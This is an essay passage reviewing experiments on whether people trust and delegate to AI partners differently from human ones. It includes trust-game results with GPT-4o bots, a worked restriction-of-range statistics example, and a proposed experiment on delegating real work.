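Another explanation is that most people look after their own interests in a game, so calling a human partner selfish may not change participants' expectations much. Calling an AI selfish may surprise them more. Participants rated how friendly and trustworthy their partner seemed before sending any tokens, but Samson and Zaleskiewicz used these ratings only to check that the descriptions had worked. They did not ask participants how many tokens they expected back. The stakes were also tiny, with each token worth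 one penny.

Making an AI seem more human doesn't appear to create an obligation towards it. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with one of four versions of a chatbot and then played a trust game with it for real rewards. The most humanlike version had a name, a more informal style and a warmer manner. People rated it as more humanlike than the plainest version but entrusted almost the same amount to both. The study was large enough to rule out all but a small average effect. Participants knew they were dealing with an AI, so respect may depend on whether the partner actually is a person. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked participants about their general trust in AI, which is different from asking how much they expected the chatbot to return.

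The best test comes from experiments that did measure expected returns. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) let people choose between partners. In each round, a participant could keep 10 points or give them to one of two candidates, who would receive 30 points and return any number of them. Before choosing, the participant could send both candidates a question and read their replies. Half the candidates were bots running on the language model GPT-4o. After choosing, but before seeing the result, participants estimated how much each candidate would return.

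When the researchers hid which partners were bots, participants chose bots and humans about equally often and expected similar returns from them. But in the first experiment, the bots returned 19 points on average and the humans returned 11. Participants could see each result, but they attributed some of the bots' higher returns to humans.

In a second experiment, some participants could see which candidates were bots. The table shows what they did in the first two rounds.

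| Type of candidate | Average expected return | Share of rounds chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.1 points | 53% |
| Bot | 13.7 points | 36% |

Participants expected at least as much from bots as from humans but chose humans more often. Neither expectations alone nor a fear of betrayal can explain this, but respect, generosity or a dislike of machines could. Choosing a human gave a real person 30 points, while choosing a bot benefited no other person, so a generous participant had a good reason to choose the human.

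This preference reversed as participants learned that bots returned more. In the second half of the game, they chose bots in 54% of rounds and humans in 39%. Jiang and colleagues found the same reversal in a third experiment with 18 rounds. The initial preference for human partners was not strong enough to outweigh a large and visible difference in returns.

These averages don't show whether expectations predict choices equally well for each kind of partner. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues on the first two experiments, reports a test that seems to address this question. People were more likely to choose a candidate the more points they expected that candidate to return. When two candidates were otherwise equally attractive, expecting one to return five points more than the other raised the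 chance of choosing it from 50% to about 83%. The strength of this link did not detectably differ between bots and humans (p = 0.838).

But this test used data from the first experiment, in which participants did not know which candidates were human and so could not feel a special obligation to them. Repeating the analysis with visible identities would be a much better test, because it would show whether a one-point rise in expected return has the same effect on choices for human and bot partners.

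### Equal effects and unequal correlations

Trust could also correlate less with delegation to people for the purely statistical reason that people may differ less in how much they trust a human partner than in how much they trust an AI.

Suppose each extra point of trust increases delegation by 10 percentage points, whether the partner is a human or an AI. Other influences, such as workload and habit, scatter people around this trend with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Trust in the AI varies widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but trust in the human has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The correlation is:

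correlation = (effect of trust × spread of trust) ÷ √[(effect of trust × spread of trust)² + (other spread)²]

For the AI, this is 15 ÷ √(15² + 20²) = 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60. For the human, it is 5 ÷ √(5² + 20²) = 5 ÷ 20.6 = 0.24. Trust has the same effect on each person's delegation in both cases, but it accounts for much less of the difference between people when the partner is human. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

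The lower correlation is also harder to detect. Researchers would need about 134 people to have an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant, compared with about 20 for the AI. If they tested 50 people with each partner, they would almost always detect the link for the AI but would miss the link for the human about 60% of the time. They might then report that trust predicts delegation to AI but not to people, even though trust has the same effect in both cases.

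A significant result for one partner and a non-significant result for the other is therefore not evidence that the effect of trust differs between them. Researchers need to test that difference directly, usually by analysing both groups together and estimating how much the effect of trust changes with the kind of partner. In this example the true change is zero.

The two correlations do differ, so a test that finds a difference between them is correct. That result is useful to an employer who wants to know whether a trust survey can identify the people who delegate most. But someone who wants to know whether raising trust would change behaviour needs to compare the effect of one extra point of trust, which is the same for both partners.

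That comparison can require a very large experiment. Suppose an extra point of trust increased delegation by 10 percentage points for the AI and 5 for the human. With the same spreads as before, researchers would need about 560 people paired with each partner to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of the uncertainty would come from the group with the human partner, where trust hardly varies and its effect is therefore hard to measure.

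We don't know how often restriction of range explains real results. In Dvorak and colleagues' questionnaire, ratings of trustworthiness varied less for humans than for AI, but the standard deviations were 0.71 and 0.81, a much smaller gap than in the example. If we keep the example's spread of 1.5 for the AI and reduce the human spread in the same proportion, the correlations become 0.60 for the AI and 0.55 for the human, so restriction of range would be a minor factor. Researchers who compare partners could settle this for their own data by reporting the spread of trust for each one.

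In the blame experiment, delegating to a machine that failed raised people's rewards significantly, while delegating to a human who failed did not. That contrast doesn't establish that the gains differ, and Feier and colleagues did not report a test of whether they do. We estimate from their averages and p-values that the gain was about €0.35 larger with the machine, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −€0.18 to €0.87 (p ≈ 0.2). People may well be more lenient about failures by machines, but this experiment alone is only weak evidence of that.

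### From sending money to handing over work

In the trust game, anyone is able to return money, so the sender only has to judge whether the receiver will want to. When someone asks an AI agent to book a flight, the main question is often whether it can do the job. The game may therefore be a poor guide to delegation that depends mostly on skill.

The warmth experiment fits this distinction. Good intentions increased the amount sent by 2.15 tokens on average, about three times as much as the highest skill rating did (0.67 tokens). It isn't clear what skill would mean for a partner who only decides how much money to return. People can trust AI less than a person with their money but more with a chess problem. Samson and Zaleskiewicz cite an experiment on solving chess puzzles in which people trusted AI teammates more than human ones, and highly competent teammates more than less competent ones.

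Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment treated ChatGPT differently depending on whether it acted for them or for the other player. Among those who could delegate their own decisions to ChatGPT, more than half let it decide whether to send money in the trust game. Yet senders were less willing to send money when ChatGPT would decide how much to return. Dvorak and colleagues point out that people who delegated did not have to write a justification for their decision, so convenience may explain some of the delegation. But the two roles also raise different worries, because the receiver's interests conflicted with the participant's.

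A colleague's work usually depends on both skill and motive. A colleague may be able to write a good report but put it off to finish something else. Questionnaires designed for automation mostly measure perceived reliability and competence, so they could miss much of what people consider before delegating to a colleague. If so, trust scores would predict delegation to people less well than delegation to machines because the questions suit machines better. Researchers could check this by asking separately whether the partner can do the task and whether the partner will make the effort.

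Colleagues also know each other and expect to meet again, while most trust games pair strangers for a single exchange. Glaeser et al. found that people who had known each other longer or had more friends in common generally sent and returned more money. Respect may matter less between colleagues who have already proved themselves, but other social concerns can take its place, such as wanting to divide work equally or worrying about how they look to others.

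An experiment on real work could separate these influences better than another money game. Researchers could give participants a task to do themselves or delegate to a partner. They would describe the partner as human or AI, highly or moderately skilled, and paid only for good work or paid regardless of quality. Before each choice, they would ask participants how well they expect the partner to do. If respect or a fear of betrayal weakens the link between trust and delegation to people, these expectations should predict delegation less well for a partner described as human, even when the described skill and pay are the same.
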